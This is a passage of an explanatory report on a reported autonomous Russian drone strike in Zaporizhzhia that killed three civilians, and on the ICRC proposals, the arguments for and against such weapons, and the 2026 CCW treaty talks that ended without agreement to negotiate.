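The attack would therefore have breached three of the proposed restrictions, but not the ban on targeting people. A treaty with only that ban would not have covered the drone that killed three civilians. If Alexander Kokhanovskyy's account is right, such a treaty would have applied to the Ukrainian test, in which the reported dead were soldiers.

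The restrictions would also be easier to enforce than existing law with the kind of evidence found in Zaporizhzhia. An investigator who has an intact drone without a receiver needs little more to show that nobody supervised it. Existing law requires the investigator to find out what the planners knew about the station and how much damage they expected.

The ICRC said in 2021 that its proposals were in line with how armed forces then used autonomous weapons, mostly against military objects, away from civilians and under close supervision. It warned that armed forces were interested in using them in cities, against more kinds of target and with less supervision. The reported attack on the gas station fits that warning closely.

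### The argument that such weapons could spare civilians

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, set out the opposing case in a 2013 report that Rešlová also reprints. Supporters of that case argue that a robot only has to be better than the people who would otherwise make the decision, not perfect. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had proposed an "ethical governor", software that would keep a military robot within the law. Heyns added that if robots could be made to comply with the law better than people, there might even be an obligation to use them.

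Nasu similarly asked why using a drone that can pick out a military target and do little or no harm to civilians should be less humane than using long-range artillery that hits everything in an area.

This argument is strong when the alternative is a large bomb. Russia was also dropping guided bombs on Zaporizhzhia that can weigh hundreds of kilograms, far more than a Molniya's charge. A small drone that reliably hit a fuel depot could well kill fewer people than a bomb that landed near the depot.

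But the benefit depends on what the software recognises. Software trained only to find propane tanks protects people only if they are a safe distance from the tanks. Investigators have not reported that the Molniya could recognise people and abort an attack.

A bomb may also be the wrong comparison, because where jamming is weak the alternative is a piloted drone with the same small charge and somebody watching the screen. Because a Molniya is so cheap, planners can afford to attack places where they might never have used a bomb or a missile, so the total harm to civilians could rise even if each strike did less damage.

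### The appeal of 24 August and the September text

The treaty talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states and separate protocols for weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. They had been discussing autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations on binding rules to begin in 2026.

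On 24 August, the day the Times published its investigation, Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, renewed a joint appeal for such rules. *World must rein in autonomous weapons*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reported their warning that the world was "dangerously close" to a future in which these weapons could target humans. Arslan (2026), in *BM ve Kızılhaç, otonom silah sistemlerine yasak ve kısıtlamalar getirme çağrısını yineledi*, reported that they called machines targeting people a moral red line. "Dangerously close" implies that they did not think anyone had crossed that line yet, though the Ukrainian test would have crossed it if Kokhanovskyy's account is right.

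In early September the CCW's expert group agreed on a text that could become the basis of a treaty, according to Дзеркало тижня's *У Женеві 128 держав погодили міжнародні правила для автономної зброї*. The news agency AFP reported that the 128 states had agreed on their first shared definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The text describes human control as necessary but is not binding. Human Rights Watch said that wording on reliability and predictability was cut because the United States and Russia objected, according to Perspektif's *Ölümcül Otonom Silahlar İçin BM’de Ne Kararlaştırıldı?* (2026). That wording would have been especially relevant to the Zaporizhzhia strike, in which an experimental drone missed its target and hit a wall.

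### Who cited the strike

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, was the most prominent official to cite the Zaporizhzhia deaths. On 7 September he told the UN Human Rights Council that he was shocked by reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three people in Ukraine. AFP quoted him as placing the deaths in August, when the Times reported them, although the strike was in July. He also mentioned reports that Ukraine had tested such weapons in combat, and supported an urgent ban on weapons that can kill without human involvement.

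Five days later, Staples cited the strike in the PeaceQuest newsletter and warned that nothing prevented the next such drone from being trained on people. In October, Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* (2026) linked the strike to the coming conference in Geneva. Additional Protocol I applies to attacks with any weapon, so the claim in the headline that no treaty covers such weapons yet is true only in the sense that no treaty deals with them specifically.

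The main reports of the November conference do not show that any state, the ICRC or the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots cited the strike. Some of the 128 governments may have mentioned it in statements that the press did not cover. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists said drones able to strike independently had already been deployed in "some select instances", but it does not name one.

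A diplomat might have had good reasons to leave the strike out, since the evidence about the software came from one side of the war and that side was testing similar drones. There is no direct evidence that either reason influenced diplomats.

### What governments wanted

On 22 October, 50 states led by Ireland, including France, Germany, Brazil and Mexico, called for a mandate to negotiate. They proposed 25 days of talks in 2027, after which an expert group would present a draft protocol, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report.

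Russia and the United States led the resistance, and Israel also opposed a timetable for binding rules. The US largely preferred to let each state set its own controls in line with existing law. Under that approach, the general rules on targets and precautions would determine whether an attack like the one in Zaporizhzhia was legal, and Russia would decide for itself what extra controls its drones needed.

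Mako wrote in August that Ukraine had supported resolutions on the human role in the use of force and officially did not field weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. But Ukraine had tested such a drone in Crimea, and a binding requirement for human supervision would have restricted that drone as well as Russia's Molniyas.

The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, also took up the subject, but its resolutions on such matters do not bind states. In 2026, 163 states backed its resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. A similar resolution had received 166 votes in December 2024, with only Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. Support was already very broad before the strike, and the deaths do not seem to have changed it much.

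### The Seventh Review Conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Tariq Rauf, a former nuclear-agency official, said in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) that Russia blocked the opening session over the European Union's right to speak. The conference never formally adopted its agenda, and delegates worked informally all week.

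By the middle of the week, the Stop Killer Robots coalition counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). On 18 November the ICRC warned in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) that states had to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of the bargaining. Magnus Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that favours a treaty, but Rauf described the final wording in the same way. The table shows how the proposal became weaker.

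| Time | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Earlier in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" suggested instead of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" instead of "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
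| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Løvold wrote that the United States and Russia both gradually weakened the text, but he attributed the last objections to Russia alone. Russia reportedly refused to accept the words "negotiate" or "prohibitions and restrictions", although the CCW's full title begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions". The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind.

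The talks ended just before five in the morning on 21 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). States now have until 2028 to work on an instrument whose content and legal force are undecided, and any of them can still block it. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that others might view it less favourably. Three days later, Guterres again called for binding rules at the Security Council, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *BM Genel Sekreteri Guterres'ten ölümcül otonom silah sistemlerine yönelik düzenleme çağrısı*.

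Nasu had predicted this kind of difficulty in 2021. He argued that a weapons treaty works only when states share a political interest in it and the weapon's drawbacks outweigh its benefits to them. Russia and Ukraine both have strong reasons to want drones that jamming cannot stop, so neither condition seems likely to hold while their war continues.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate among themselves outside the CCW. They would not need Russia's consent, but their treaty would bind only the countries that joined it. Rauf compared this with the Oslo Process, which produced a ban on cluster munitions in 2008. Russia, Ukraine and the United States have not joined that ban. Rauf said that whether supporters try this approach will depend on the next two years of talks.
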